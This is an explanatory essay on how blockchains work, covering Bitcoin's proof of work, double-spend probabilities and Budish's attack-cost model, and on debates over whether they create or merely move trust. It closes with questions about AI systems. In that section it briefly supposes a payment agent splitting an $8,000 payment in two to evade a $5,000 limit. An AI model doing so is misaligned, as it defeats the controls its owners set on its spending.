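# Blockchain as a trust mechanism, and what it can and cannot guarantee about AI systems

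## How a blockchain works and what Bitcoin was built to do

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies. The computers add entries in batches called blocks, and each block contains a hash of the block before it. A hash is a short fingerprint of data. It changes if the data changes, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same hash. A later change to an old entry is therefore detectable, because the hash of the altered block no longer matches the one stored in the next block. Bitcoin, an electronic currency whose software came out in January 2009, made the technique famous, and most later cryptocurrencies use variations of its design. Engineers and companies have since proposed blockchains for settling accounts between banks, registering property and voting. More recently, they have proposed using them to record what an AI system did, support claims about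 which model ran, and limit what a system may do with money.

Bitcoin's designer wanted to stop people from spending the same electronic coin twice, and to do so without a bank.

### The double-spending problem

A file is much easier to copy than a banknote. *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1990) starts from a scheme in which a bank puts its digital signature on each coin. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check, so a customer cannot forge a coin. The customer can still give the same genuine coin to two shops. In the original scheme, a shopkeeper's only protection was to call the bank during the sale and ask whether the coin had already been deposited.

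The three cryptographers found a way to skip the call to the bank, but the bank can then catch Alice only after she has spent a coin twice. Each coin hides her account number many times over, each time split into two halves that reveal nothing separately. When she pays, the shop sends a random challenge, and she must open one half of every pair. If she spends the coin again elsewhere, the second shop's challenge will almost certainly differ somewhere, so the bank will hold both halves of some pair and can read off her account number. *Online Cash Checks*, a related paper by Chaum, argues that accountability after the fact is enough for small sums, but that payments must go online where nobody may spend beyond their funds. In both the online and offline versions, a bank issues the coins and keeps the list of those already spent.

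On 31 October 2008, someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto, whose identity remains unknown, announced a different design on a cryptography mailing list. The post, *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper* (Nakamoto, 2008), listed "No mint or other trusted parties" among the design's main properties. The attached paper, *Bitcoin*, explains that a person receiving a coin needs to know that the previous owner did not sign it over to somebody else earlier. The mint could check this because it knew of all transactions. *Bitcoin* concludes that to remove the mint, everyone must announce transactions publicly, and participants need a way to agree on a single order in which the transactions arrived.

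### Nakamoto's design

A coin is a chain of signatures. To pay someone, the owner signs a hash of the previous transaction together with the recipient's public key, which is the published counterpart of the recipient's secret key. Anyone can follow the signatures back and confirm that each owner had the right to pass the coin on. The system has no names or accounts. Anyone who holds the secret key can spend the coin, including a thief who has copied the key.

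Signatures show who may spend a coin, but the ledger is needed to establish the order of spending, and the ledger relies on hashes. Bitcoin uses a standard hash function, SHA-256, which turns an input of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, estimates that finding any two inputs with the same fingerprint would take about 2^128 attempts. At its 2015 speed, the whole Bitcoin network would have needed some 36 trillion years to make that many.

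Computers on the network, called nodes, gather new transactions into a block. The software arranges them in a Merkle tree by hashing each transaction, then joining the hashes in pairs and hashing each pair, and repeating this until one hash, the root, remains. Only the root goes into the block's header, along with the hash of the previous header. Changing one transaction changes the root and therefore the header's hash, which no longer matches the hash stored in the next block. Repairing that block changes its own hash, and so on to the end of the chain. The tree also makes it possible to prove that a payment is among a thousand in a block with only about ten hashes, those along the path from the payment up to the root. A phone can therefore check a payment while storing only the headers, which are about 80 bytes each and add up to 4.2 megabytes a year. Nakamoto noted that a user who holds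 only headers has not checked the transactions, so an attacker who overpowers the network can fool that user with invented ones.

Bitcoin's data structure comes almost unchanged from papers on timestamping documents that Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta wrote in the 1990s, as Narayanan and Clark showed in ACM Queue in 2017. Someone who rewrites an old entry in a chain of hashes can recompute all the later hashes within moments, producing another consistent chain. A reader who kept a copy of a recent hash will notice the change, but a newcomer who sees both chains can't tell which is the original. Commercial timestamping services solved this problem by printing a hash from time to time in a newspaper, where nobody could recall and edit it.

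Nakamoto's substitute for the newspaper was proof of work. A block is valid only if the hash of its header falls below a target value, which in practice means the hash begins with a certain number of zeros. Since the output of a hash function is unpredictable, the only way to find a valid hash is to keep changing an arbitrary number in the header, called the nonce, and computing the hash again. Yaga and colleagues ran a simplified version on an old computer, searching for a number that, when added to the word "blockchain", gives a hash with six leading zeros in hexadecimal notation, where each digit has sixteen possible values. The search took 10,730,896 guesses and 54 seconds. With seven zeros it took 934,224,175 guesses and 78 minutes. An extra zero multiplies the number of guesses by sixteen on average, but here the increase was 87-fold because luck plays a large part in any single search.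 Checking the answer takes one hash in either case. Bitcoin resets the target every 2,016 blocks so that the network finds a block about every ten minutes, however many machines join.

This puzzle makes the ledger's history hard to rewrite, because anyone who changes an old block must redo the work for that block and every block since. It also stands in for a vote by giving participants influence in proportion to their computing power. Counting participants would not work in an open network, because one person can pose as a thousand (computer scientists call this a Sybil attack), but doing so does not give that person more computing power.

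Nodes settle disagreements by accepting the valid chain with the most work in it, which Nakamoto called the "longest" chain. Two nodes sometimes find different blocks at nearly the same time, and part of the network builds on each. When someone finds the next block, the branch it extends has more work, and all the nodes switch to it. Transactions that were only in the abandoned block go back into the queue. If the two branches contained conflicting payments with the same coin, only one survives, which is how the network prevents double spending without a mint. A payment in the newest block is provisional because that block may still be abandoned.

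People run all this hardware because the system pays them. Whoever finds a block may include a transaction that creates new coins for themselves, which is why the activity is called mining. They also collect any fees that payers offered. In *Bitcoin v0.1 released*, the message that accompanied the software, Nakamoto (2009) fixed the total at 21 million coins, with half to be issued in the first four years, a quarter in the next four, and so on. A block earned its miner 50 coins at the start, 12.5 in 2017 and 3.125 after the 2024 halving. A miner who includes an invalid transaction loses the reward because other miners will not build on that block. Narayanan and Clark see this arrangement as Nakamoto's real originality and point out that it is circular. The currency has value only if the ledger is secure, the ledger is secure only if many people mine, and they mine only if the currency has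 value. Earlier proposals had treated the puzzle solutions themselves as money and had no good way to settle disputes about who owned what.

### The odds of reversing a payment

A buyer could pay a merchant and, while waiting for the goods, secretly mine a branch in which the same coins go back to the buyer. If the secret branch overtakes the public one, every node will switch to it and the payment will vanish. Nakamoto calculated how likely this is.

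If an attacker has a share q of the network's computing power and everyone else has p = 1 − q, the attacker finds the next block with probability q. An attacker who is z blocks behind can keep trying indefinitely, like a gambler with unlimited credit trying to break even. The probability of ever catching up is (q/p)^z if q < p, and 1 otherwise.

The merchant waits until z blocks have followed the payment, but does not know how many the attacker has found in secret by then. Nakamoto assumed that the honest blocks took the average time. The attacker's count then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for independent random events, with mean λ = z·q/p. One multiplies the probability of each count k by the chance of catching up from there, and adds up the products. After some rearranging:

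P = 1 − Σ (from k = 0 to z) [ λ^k · e^(−λ) / k! ] · [ 1 − (q/p)^(z−k) ]

If the attacker has a tenth of the computing power (q = 0.1) and the recipient waits for five blocks, λ is 0.56, so the attacker will have found about half a block on average. The terms of the sum are as follows.

| Blocks found in secret | Probability | Chance of catching up from there | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 0.002% | 0.001% |
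| 1 | 31.9% | 0.015% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 0.14% | 0.012% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.020% |
| 4 | 0.23% | 11% | 0.025% |
| 5 or more | 0.03% | 100% | 0.028% |

The total is 0.09%, which matches Nakamoto's table (0.0009137). Most of it comes from the bottom rows, where the attacker was very lucky early on. If the attacker has 30% of the computing power, the expected number of secret blocks rises to 2.1, the chance of making up a single block rises from 11% to 43%, and the overall chance of success after five blocks rises to almost 18% (0.1773523). The merchant would have to wait for 24 blocks, by Nakamoto's calculation, to push that chance below one in a thousand.

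These numbers slightly understate the risk, because they assume that honest blocks take exactly the average time. When the blocks are slower, the attacker has longer to work. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2017), in *Double spend races*, replaced the Poisson distribution with the exact one (a negative binomial) and got 0.18% where Nakamoto had 0.09%, and 19.8% where he had 17.7%. They also proved that the probability falls exponentially as the merchant waits, which Nakamoto had only asserted. The correction matters most for strong attackers. Against one with 45% of the computing power, the wait for a risk below one in a thousand is 539 blocks, not 340. That takes about a week, since the public chain grows more slowly while nearly half of the machines work on a secret one. A merchant can also take the actual waiting time into account, using a calculator that Bitcoin Optech, which publishes technical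 material on Bitcoin, based on their analysis.

An attacker with half or more of the computing power (q ≥ 0.5) will eventually catch up from any number of blocks behind, so a recipient cannot wait long enough to be safe. Nakamoto stated at the outset that, for the system to be secure, honest nodes must together control more computing power than any cooperating group of attackers. Even a majority attacker cannot create coins from nothing or spend coins that never belonged to it, because the other nodes still check signatures and amounts. But it can take back its own payments and, as Yaga and colleagues add, keep chosen people's transactions out of the ledger.

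A guarantee is a property that holds whenever a stated list of assumptions holds. For Bitcoin's guarantee against double-spending, the assumptions include sound signatures and hashes, messages that reach most of the network reasonably soon, a recipient who waits for confirmations, and an honest majority of computing power. Mathematics supports the first assumption fairly well but can't support the last, which is about who owns the machines and what those owners want. Nakamoto defended this last assumption on economic grounds, arguing that someone with that much computing power would earn more by mining honestly than by ruining the currency they are paid in. That is plausible for a thief, but less so for an attacker with some other reason to change the ledger.

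### Proof of stake, smart contracts and permissioned ledgers

Proof of work is one example of a consensus mechanism, the rules by which computers holding copies of a ledger agree on the next block. The main alternative, proof of stake, uses money in place of computing power. Participants lock up some of the currency as a deposit, and their chance of writing the next block is proportional to it, so a user with 42% of the deposits writes about 42% of the blocks. Some versions add rounds of voting among the depositors. Proof of stake saves nearly all the electricity that proof of work uses, but a depositor can back two rival branches at once without giving anything up, whereas a miner would have to divide the machines between them. Ethereum, the best-known blockchain after Bitcoin, switched from proof of work to proof of stake in September 2022, and it confiscates part of the deposit of anyone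 who signs conflicting blocks. Proof of stake still requires an assumption about honesty, but about the currency's owners rather than the miners. In systems that vote, honest depositors usually have to hold more than two thirds of the deposits.

Ethereum widened the use of blockchains when it launched in 2015. Bitcoin's ledger holds payments with fairly simple conditions attached. Ethereum's also holds smart contracts, which are programs that hold assets and run as written when someone calls them. The lawyer and computer scientist Nick Szabo had proposed the idea in 1994, but it needed a ledger that both parties would accept. A typical use is a swap in which the program releases the payment if and only if the other side hands over the asset, so neither party has to go first. The caller pays a fee for the computation, and a cap on running time keeps a program with an endless loop from tying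 up the network.

Every node that runs a smart contract must arrive at the same result, or the copies of the ledger would diverge. The contract therefore cannot look up outside information, because two nodes that fetched the same web page a second apart might see different prices. Someone has to submit that information as data, and a service that does this is called an oracle. If the asset in the swap is a digital token on the same blockchain, the contract needs no oracle. If it is a parcel, the contract relies on a courier's scanner or a person to report the delivery, and it will pay out even if the report is false.

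Bitcoin and Ethereum are public blockchains, which anyone can read and help maintain. A permissioned ledger is instead run by approved parties, such as a group of banks. The members know one another and can sue or expel a cheat, so they don't need mining and can use older, faster methods of agreement. Computer scientists had worked out these methods by the 1990s for networks with some faulty machines. Narayanan and Clark observe that permissioned ledgers leave out most of what was new in Bitcoin. Their records are also easier to change. Yaga and colleagues point out that the owner or consortium can replace any number of blocks. Whether that is a defect depends on who the outsiders are and whether they have reason to trust the group.

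### Four questions about an AI system

Bitcoin's ledger is unusual because the payments it records exist only as entries in it, so a valid entry is a valid payment. An AI system runs on a company's servers, and a ledger holds at most a description of what it does. Someone who wants to rely on the system may therefore have several different questions, and answering one may do little to answer another.

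Suppose a firm uses an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text, to pay its suppliers. At the end of the year, an auditor finds a log entry for a payment of 4,000 dollars in March and wants to know whether anyone has altered it. Hashes and blocks were designed to answer this question, and the auditor can hope for a firm answer, but only about the time since the entry was written.

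The entry also names the model that approved the payment, but that name may be false. The provider may have promised a large, well-tested model and run a cheaper one to save money. An unaltered log would still contain the false name, so the auditor needs evidence about the computation itself to confirm which model produced the output.

The firm also has a rule that the agent may pay only suppliers on an approved list, up to 5,000 dollars at a time. A program can check each payment against a rule like this before any money moves, provided that somebody has written the rule precisely and the agent has no other way to move the money.

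The system may have behaved badly even if the log is intact, the right model ran, and each payment was within the rules. The invoice may have been a forgery that a careful clerk would have caught, or the agent may have split a payment of 8,000 dollars in two to stay under the limit. Yaga and colleagues wrote of human users that a blockchain can enforce transaction rules but "cannot enforce a user code of conduct", and the same is true of software that makes payments on a user's behalf.

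## The case that a blockchain creates trust

People who say blockchains solve a problem of trust don't all mean the same thing by the word. Nick Szabo, who proposed smart contracts, regards trust as a weakness that good design minimizes. The Economist described it as something a machine could produce. Kevin Werbach, a professor of legal studies at the Wharton School, believes Bitcoin introduced a new form of it. But their arguments all start from the cost and risk of middlemen, and Szabo had worked out that part years before Bitcoin existed.

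### The cost of a trusted third party

Designers of secure systems often assume that a "trusted third party" will vouch for people's identities or keep a list honestly, and they leave somebody else to set up that organisation. Szabo (2001), in *Trusted Third Parties are Security Holes*, argued that this leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved. He had helped to build a certificate authority, a trusted third party that confirms a website belongs to the people who claim to run it. The encryption software cost each user a few dollars, but Verisign, the leading authority, charged several hundred dollars for a certificate, and applying for one took far longer than setting up the software. Because the standards for secure websites required a certificate, the authorities also decided who could have a secure website.

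Computing gets cheaper every year, whereas a trustworthy organisation needs auditors, lawyers and vetted staff for as long as it operates. Szabo therefore advised designers to start with the third party, work out what it would cost and how it could fail, and accept a slower or more complicated protocol if that reduced the third party's role. He did not object to established institutions such as Visa, on which he said the economy depends, but to creating new ones without counting the cost. He thought the vocabulary of trust hid the problem, and endorsed a proposal to replace "trusts" with "is vulnerable to", so that a bank's customer would be described as vulnerable to the bank.

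Szabo conceded that every protocol has holes of this kind, because none avoids such assumptions entirely. But a designer can often replace a large organisation with a small one and some mathematics. His example was digital money that the programmer Hal Finney had built on a secure circuit board, which let users check remotely which program the board was running. They still depended on the board's manufacturer, but the server's operator could no longer cheat them by secretly changing the program. Szabo also recommended spreading a job across many computers, so that the result stays correct even if some of their owners are dishonest.

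Nakamoto (2009) made a similar complaint about money in *Bitcoin open source implementation of P2P currency*, a post dated 11 February. The root problem with conventional currency, Nakamoto wrote, was "all the trust that's required to make it work". People have to trust the central bank not to debase the currency. They also have to trust commercial banks with their privacy and with their deposits, which the banks lend out while keeping only a fraction in reserve. Nakamoto compared bank customers to people who shared a large computer a generation earlier, when an administrator could read anybody's files and might do so on a superior's orders. Strong encryption took that power away, and Nakamoto wanted the same for money. In a follow-up message, Nakamoto blamed central control for the failure of the electronic currencies of the 1990s and described Bitcoin as probably the first attempt at a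 "non-trust-based system".

Bitcoin's guarantee is somewhat weaker than the comparison with encryption suggests. An encrypted file stays private as long as the key is secret and the mathematics holds, no matter how many people are dishonest. Bitcoin's order of payments also depends on honest miners controlling most of the computing power. Bitcoin replaced the administrator with a crowd of financially motivated miners.

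### Computers in place of institutions

In October 2015 The Economist ran a cover story on blockchains titled "The trust machine". It argued that the ledger mattered more than the coins, because it lets people who have no particular confidence in each other deal directly, without a neutral authority. The article's phrase "a machine for creating trust" still appears in academic surveys such as *Trust in blockchain-based systems*. The article suggested land registries as one use and mentioned that Honduras was interested. *Why we must regulate the blockchain* (Werbach, 2018) reports that a pioneering project to register land titles there failed amid disputes with local officials. A ledger can stop an official from secretly altering a title, but someone still has to settle who owns the land before the title is recorded.

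Szabo's *Money, Blockchains, and Social Scalability* (2017) makes the argument more carefully and adds a theory. It starts from the estimate that people can keep up personal relationships with only about 150 others. Larger groups need institutions that protect members from one another, such as law, money and markets. Adam Smith observed that a labourer's woollen coat is the work of many people, most of whom will never meet. Szabo uses "social scalability" to mean how many people, and how varied, can take part in an institution before the dangers and effort of dealing with one another outweigh the benefits.

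Most online services do badly by this standard. Whoever administers a server can read, alter or delete anything on it. Users' only protection is a set of expensive human institutions whose reach often ends at national borders. Banks handle the danger by employing people to check one another's work, while a blockchain uses computers to do the checking. This is very wasteful by ordinary engineering standards. Thousands of machines repeat the same work, the network handles far fewer payments than Visa, and Szabo estimated in 2017 that mining used more than 500 megawatts of electricity. He still considers it worthwhile because people cost far more than computers and the gap widens every year. A blockchain also lets someone in Albania pay someone in Zimbabwe without first finding a bank or a court that both of them accept.

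Szabo acknowledges that the bargain covers only the work that computers can take over. He compares a blockchain to amber, which preserves whatever falls into it, and says it protects "truth and lies" alike from later alteration. He also calls miners "partially trusted fiduciaries" and accepts that users who can't judge the code must put a great deal of faith in the developers. He claims only that Bitcoin has replaced a single intermediary whom everybody had to trust completely with several partly trusted ones, which is much easier to defend than the claim that it is "trustless".

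### Werbach's four architectures

*Who Can You Trust?*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, sets out the four "architectures" of trust in Werbach's book *The Blockchain and the New Architecture of Trust*. Peer-to-peer trust rests on shared morals and reputation, as when a shopkeeper gives a neighbour credit. Leviathan trust, named after Thomas Hobbes's book about the state, relies on the state, as when two wary firms sign a contract because they expect a court to enforce it. Intermediary trust puts a company between the parties, as a credit card network stands between a shopper and a shop. In Werbach's view, Bitcoin added a fourth, distributed trust.

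Unlike the shopkeeper, the firms and the card user, a Bitcoin user can't say whom they are trusting, or at least doesn't need to. According to Wharton's description of the book, users trust the system "without necessarily trusting any of its components". Because the other nodes check every block, a single dishonest miner can do little harm.

Systems that don't depend on any one person's honesty existed before Bitcoin. A bank has one clerk check another's figures, and Szabo calls the accountants and other staff who do this in traditional finance a "human blockchain". But the clerks all work for the bank, which can instruct them to falsify its books. Bitcoin adds independence to distributed trust, since no one employs all of its miners, but this safeguard lasts only as long as the miners really are independent.

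*The Trust Architecture of Blockchain*, a report by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy on a talk Werbach gave there, lists the practical benefits he sees. The system has no single point of failure, and no company in the middle can exploit a monopoly. A shared ledger also saves firms the work of reconciliation, which is finding out why their figures differ when each keeps its own books. The Issues review explains that a blockchain is slow at recording any one transaction but efficient at getting everyone to agree on the state of the whole ledger. This benefit doesn't depend on mining, and a permissioned ledger could provide it too.

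Werbach thinks that Nakamoto's system still requires trust. He distinguishes the power to change the protocol, much of which is held by a small group of developers and large miners, from the power to change the record, which nobody has unless they can overpower the rest of the network. He also thinks that the system needs courts, and in *Trust, But Verify* (Werbach, 2016) he warned that blockchain systems with no connection to legal enforcement could be counterproductive or even dangerous. He sees distributed trust as working alongside the trust that the state provides, and he expects the law to determine which blockchains succeed.

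### Trust, reliance, confidence and verification

Much of the disagreement over the word "trustless" comes from using "trust" to mean different things. The broadest is reliance, which means acting on the expectation that something will work, as a driver relies on brakes. Trust in the narrower sense is reliance on someone who could choose to let you down. *How to Govern the Confidence Machine?* (De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, 2025) gives the example of parents who leave their children with a babysitter. The parents know that something could go wrong, decide to accept the risk, and will feel betrayed if it does.

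The sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished confidence from trust. Confidence is reliance on something with little or no sense of risk, because it has worked before or because institutions stand behind it. Someone who uses a cash machine has confidence in the banking system without needing an opinion about any particular banker. If the machine fails, the customer blames the system. Verification means checking for oneself, which reduces the need for both trust and confidence. A person who runs a full Bitcoin node verifies every signature and amount, while someone whose phone stores only block headers leaves that to others. Many blockchain users also rely on others for these checks, although "Don't trust, verify" is a popular slogan among them.

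*Blockchain as a confidence machine* (De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, 2020) had used the same distinction to argue that a blockchain produces confidence in a procedure rather than trust in a person. A central bank can decide to issue more money, whereas Bitcoin's program is public, so anyone who understands it can predict how many coins each block will create. Most users never read the program, just as airline passengers don't study aerodynamics. Passengers know that planes seldom crash and that engineers and regulators have examined them. Bitcoin's users know that the system has run for years, that many programmers have inspected it, and that miners earn money by following the rules, so they can form firm expectations about how it will process a payment while knowing nothing about the people who maintain it.

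This describes Bitcoin better than "trustless" does, but De Filippi and colleagues accept that confidence in the procedure still depends on trust in the people around it. The miners must not collude, and in September 2019 the three largest mining pools, groups that combine their computing power and share the rewards, had nearly half of Bitcoin's total. A few developers decide which changes enter the main software, and exchanges and regulators have influence too. De Filippi and colleagues conclude that the technology moves trust from a central authority to this wider group, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier considers a poor trade.

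Another difficulty with their word, "confidence", is that they use it for a state of mind, and people can be confident for bad reasons. A phone owner who has never heard of mining pools feels no risk from them but is still exposed to it. Studying a blockchain's users can therefore show whether it makes them confident, but evidence about the ledger is needed to tell whether they are right to be.

### Bitcoin's record

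Bitcoin's ledger has been running for nearly eighteen years, since its first block on 3 January 2009. When Szabo wrote in 2017 that there had been almost no financial loss on the chain itself, all the coins together were worth about $16 billion. Their total value peaked at more than $2 trillion in October 2025. Thieves therefore had a strong incentive to reverse large payments, yet there is no known case of an attacker out-mining the rest of the network to undo a deeply confirmed Bitcoin payment.

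De Filippi and colleagues go further and write that nobody has ever hacked the Bitcoin protocol, which is a little too generous. In August 2010 someone exploited a bug to create 184 billion coins. Developers released a fix within hours, and the miners who installed it built a branch without those coins. That branch overtook the original. In March 2013 two versions of the software disagreed about which blocks were valid, and the network split. In less than an hour, the developers agreed in an online chat to return to the older version. Werbach attributes the quick recovery to the support of BTC Guild, a mining pool that then had 20 to 30 percent of the computing power. The blocks on the other branch dropped out of the ledger, and a customer of one payment company used the confusion to take back about 10,000 dollars that the company had already accepted as paid. De Filippi and colleagues say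 the pools' action was in effect a majority attack, carried out to repair the system.

The record is good evidence that Bitcoin's settled payments have been very hard to reverse by force, even for someone with a great deal to gain. It is weaker evidence that proof of work alone protected them, which is the usual explanation. For years the main Bitcoin software contained checkpoints, hashes of old blocks that the developers had written into the program, and no amount of mining could have replaced the history before those. Miners have also always received generous rewards in new coins, and those rewards are shrinking. The economist Eric Budish doubts that the protection can stay affordable as the sums at stake grow. Smaller blockchains have done worse. In August 2020 attackers rewrote thousands of blocks of Ethereum Classic, a currency that used proof of work but had far less computing power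 behind it.

Users can lose money even when the ledger is intact. Werbach said in his Princeton talk that 80 percent of Bitcoin users rely on a central service to store their keys. QuadrigaCX, a cryptocurrency exchange, told its customers that millions of dollars' worth of currency had become inaccessible when its chief executive died. Those customers were trusting an intermediary, just as they would have without a blockchain. Bitcoin's eighteen years of payments are also no evidence that a blockchain entry about a house, a parcel or a computer program is true, because Bitcoin has never had to check a fact outside its own ledger.

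## The case that a blockchain only moves trust elsewhere

Nakamoto ended the Bitcoin paper by claiming to have proposed "a system for electronic transactions without relying on trust". Bruce Schneier, whose cryptography textbook is widely used, called this untrue in a February 2019 Wired essay, *There's No Good Reason to Trust Blockchain Technology*. Schneier acknowledged that Bitcoin removes certain middlemen but argued that its users still have to trust Bitcoin and everything it runs on.

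### Schneier's argument

Schneier starts with four things that make people behave well towards strangers, which he had listed in an earlier book: morals, reputation, institutions and security systems. Like Szabo, he thinks personal ties are enough only in small communities. Larger ones also need institutions, whose rules come with penalties, and security systems such as locks, alarms and audits. Banking uses all four. A bank that cheated its customers would lose its reputation and face prosecution, and its technology also makes theft difficult.

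Schneier thinks blockchain's supporters expect a security system to replace the other ways people establish trust. He objects to slogans like "in math we trust" because "verification isn't the same as trust". A valid signature on a payment proves that somebody used the right key, but not that the key's owner made the payment or that the seller will ship the goods. Most people can't check the software, so they choose a wallet or an exchange by its reputation, much as they would choose a bank.

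Schneier argues that a blockchain shifts trust from people and institutions to cryptography, software, computers and networks. A failure in any one of these may lose a user's money, usually permanently. Someone who forgets a password or puts savings into a faulty smart contract has nobody to appeal to. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak lost bitcoin worth $70,000 to a buyer who paid with a stolen credit card. Unlike the card payment, the bitcoin transfer could not be reversed.

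Schneier adds that people stay in charge of a blockchain, whatever its supporters say, because somebody must be able to fix disasters and change the rules. They do this through a hard fork, a software change incompatible with the old version, which forces everyone to choose between the two. He also argues that power over Bitcoin is concentrated in a few large miners, a few exchanges and one main manufacturer of mining machines. There is now a good deal of evidence on both claims.

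Schneier's business example is a container-tracking platform that IBM built with the shipping company Maersk. He thought such systems worked because all the firms entered their data in one place, which doesn't require a blockchain. Some companies distrusted the platform anyway because it wasn't theirs. IBM and Maersk announced its closure in 2022, citing a lack of cooperation across the industry.

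The essay ends with questions for anyone considering a blockchain. Does it change the system of trust in a meaningful way, or just shift trust around? Does it try to replace trust with verification? Does it strengthen existing relationships of trust or work against them? How could someone abuse trust in the new system, and would that be worse than the abuses possible in the old one? What would the system look like without a blockchain? Schneier expected honest answers to lead most people away from public blockchains. He wrote that he had looked at many applications, and that all of them could have had the same security without a blockchain.

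### Replies at the time

*Bruce Schneier Is Right About Blockchain's Biggest Flaw* (BreakerMag, 2019), a reply published the next day in a cryptocurrency magazine, conceded that people will always have to correct automated systems but denied that this makes the systems pointless. Szabo had compared smart contracts to vending machines. Tens of thousands of people maintain America's soda machines, and somebody refunds the customer when one jams, yet the machines still save a great deal of work. On this view, "trustless" fairly describes a routine transaction, but not the whole system around it. The article regarded hacked exchanges as the growing pains of a new technology, comparable to bank robberies when people kept their wealth in cash.

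The comparison with vending machines works well for small sums. A jammed machine costs its customer a dollar or two, whereas a faulty smart contract can lose everything it holds, as BreakerMag acknowledged. The customer gets a refund only because the machine's owner has arranged for refunds, and many smart contracts have no equivalent.

On the mailing list where Nakamoto had announced Bitcoin, the computer scientist Peter Gutmann agreed with Schneier's essay. Gutmann wrote in *Schneier in Wired* (2019) that when a conventional payment goes wrong, he trusts the bank or ultimately the courts to sort it out, and he compared a blockchain to a car "without seatbelts and brakes". In the same discussion, a contributor who signed as jamesd (2019) offered a counterexample. He wrote that he had made four purchases with bitcoin in the past few days, three of them to get around political censorship.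 This is one person's unverified account, but it points to a gap in Schneier's argument. The right to appeal to a bank or a court does little for someone whom the bank refuses to serve or the state is persecuting. Such a person may want a payment that nobody can stop, and may accept the risk of losing the money.

Schneier had also dismissed private, or permissioned, blockchains as "completely uninteresting", because engineers have long known how to keep a shared record with a list of approved contributors. In *A response to Bruce Schneier*, Ahmed Amer, a computer engineer at Santa Clara University, agreed with most of Schneier's essay but objected to this part. He pointed out that Amazon, Facebook and Google still put serious research into getting large numbers of computers to agree, and that a list of approved contributors could in principle include everyone on Earth. He compared some criticism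 of blockchains to saying that a bicycle helmet is no use on one's foot, which is true but no argument against helmets.

Amer and Schneier were partly answering different questions. Amer defended permissioned ledgers as worthwhile engineering, and Schneier had denied that they offer any new kind of security. In a later interview, *Bruce Schneier on the Crypto/Blockchain Disaster* (Cyber Protection Magazine), Schneier called a chain of hashes useful but insisted that the technology dated from the early 1980s and didn't need a blockchain. He also liked the idea of contracts that execute automatically, provided that judges can still correct mistakes.

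### Budish's limit

Schneier wrote that Bitcoin hides the cost of its trust in mining rewards, fees and electricity, but he didn't calculate how large that cost has to be. The economist Eric Budish did, in a paper first circulated in 2018 and later published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics as *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2025). Nakamoto had shown that payments are safe if honest miners hold the majority of computing power. Budish asked how much it would cost someone to acquire a majority, and how much Bitcoin must pay its miners to make that unprofitable.

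Suppose that miners run N machines and that each costs c to run for the ten minutes or so between blocks. Whoever finds a block receives a payment R, consisting of new coins and fees. Anyone may start mining, so people join while there is a profit to make and leave when there is a loss. The total cost of mining a block therefore settles at the payment for it:

N · c = R

An attacker brings A times as many machines as the honest miners have, where A is greater than 1. If the attack lasts for t blocks on average, it costs A · N · c · t. The attack is unprofitable only if this is more than the gain, V:

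A · N · c · t > V

Since N · c equals R, the two lines combine into one condition:

R > V / (A · t)

An attack lasts a few hours, but Bitcoin has to pay R for every block, whether or not anyone attacks. The recurring payment must therefore be large compared with everything an attacker could gain from a single attack.

In Budish's main example, an attacker sends payments for an hour to recipients who each wait another hour before handing anything over. Extra machines shorten the attack but cost more to run. The attack costs least with 1.43 times the honest miners' computing power, or 59% of the total, and then lasts 14 blocks on average. Multiplying the attacker's relative power by the attack's length in blocks (A · t) gives 20, so the payment for each block must be at least a twentieth of the attack's value, V. To deter an attack worth $1 billion, the network would have to pay miners $50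 million per block, which is $7.2 billion a day or $2.6 trillion a year. Deterring a $40 billion attack would require annual payments equal to the world's economic output in 2023.

Bitcoin pays miners far less than that. In early October 2026, Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* gave a price of $85,930 per bitcoin and average fees of about 0.02 bitcoin per block. Including the 3.125 new coins, each block earned its miner about $270,000. By Budish's formula, that reward deters attacks worth up to $5.4 million, and it costs about $14 billion a year. An average block carried about $120 million in payments in late 2025, according to *Sabotaging Bitcoin* (DSHR's Blog, 2025), although most of that probably came from people moving coins between their own addresses.

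The formula may even overstate Bitcoin's security, because a successful attacker also collects the rewards for the blocks in the winning branch. Budish proves that these rewards cover the entire cost of the attack if the price of bitcoin doesn't fall, the puzzle gets no harder, and the attacker's machines are as efficient as everyone else's. He considers these conditions unrealistic but useful as a benchmark.

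Ordinary security becomes cheaper per transaction as it grows. A bank branch needs only a few guards, because police can come from elsewhere and a court can jail the robber afterwards. Bitcoin has no police or courts, so its honest miners must always have more computing power than any attacker. The network uses the same amount of computing power to protect a payment for a cup of coffee as a transfer of a billion dollars. Budish estimates that trust costs American finance less than 0.1% of the value of its transactions.

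### Why nobody has attacked Bitcoin

If an attack worth more than $5.4 million were profitable, someone would presumably have tried it by now. The usual explanation for why nobody has is that attackers can't rent the machines they would need. Nakamoto expected people to mine on ordinary computers, but since 2013 miners have used specialised chips that compute SHA-256 hashes and are useless for almost anything else. An outsider would have to buy about as many as all the honest miners own. If the attack then destroyed confidence in Bitcoin and the price collapsed, the machines would be almost worthless.

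Budish accepts this and adds it to his model, so the attacker now stands to lose the purchase price of the machines as well as a few hours' running costs. He assumes that machines account for 40% of the cost of mining, and that owning one costs half its value each year in depreciation and the return investors expect. On those assumptions, the payment of October 2026 would support about $13.5 billion worth of machines. Pricing the network's computing power directly gives almost the same figure. The network was making 960 million trillion guesses a second, and new machines cost $14.11 per trillion guesses a second in December 2025, according to DSHR's Blog. The deterrent is therefore about 2,500 times larger than the first calculation suggested, which is enough to explain why Bitcoin has survived.

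But this protection works only if a successful attack would ruin Bitcoin, because otherwise the attacker could keep mining with the machines or sell them. If the price collapsed, holders would lose their savings, and anyone who had bet on the fall would profit heavily. A summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at Budish's university, calls the choice between great expense and vulnerability to collapse a "pick-your-poison conundrum".

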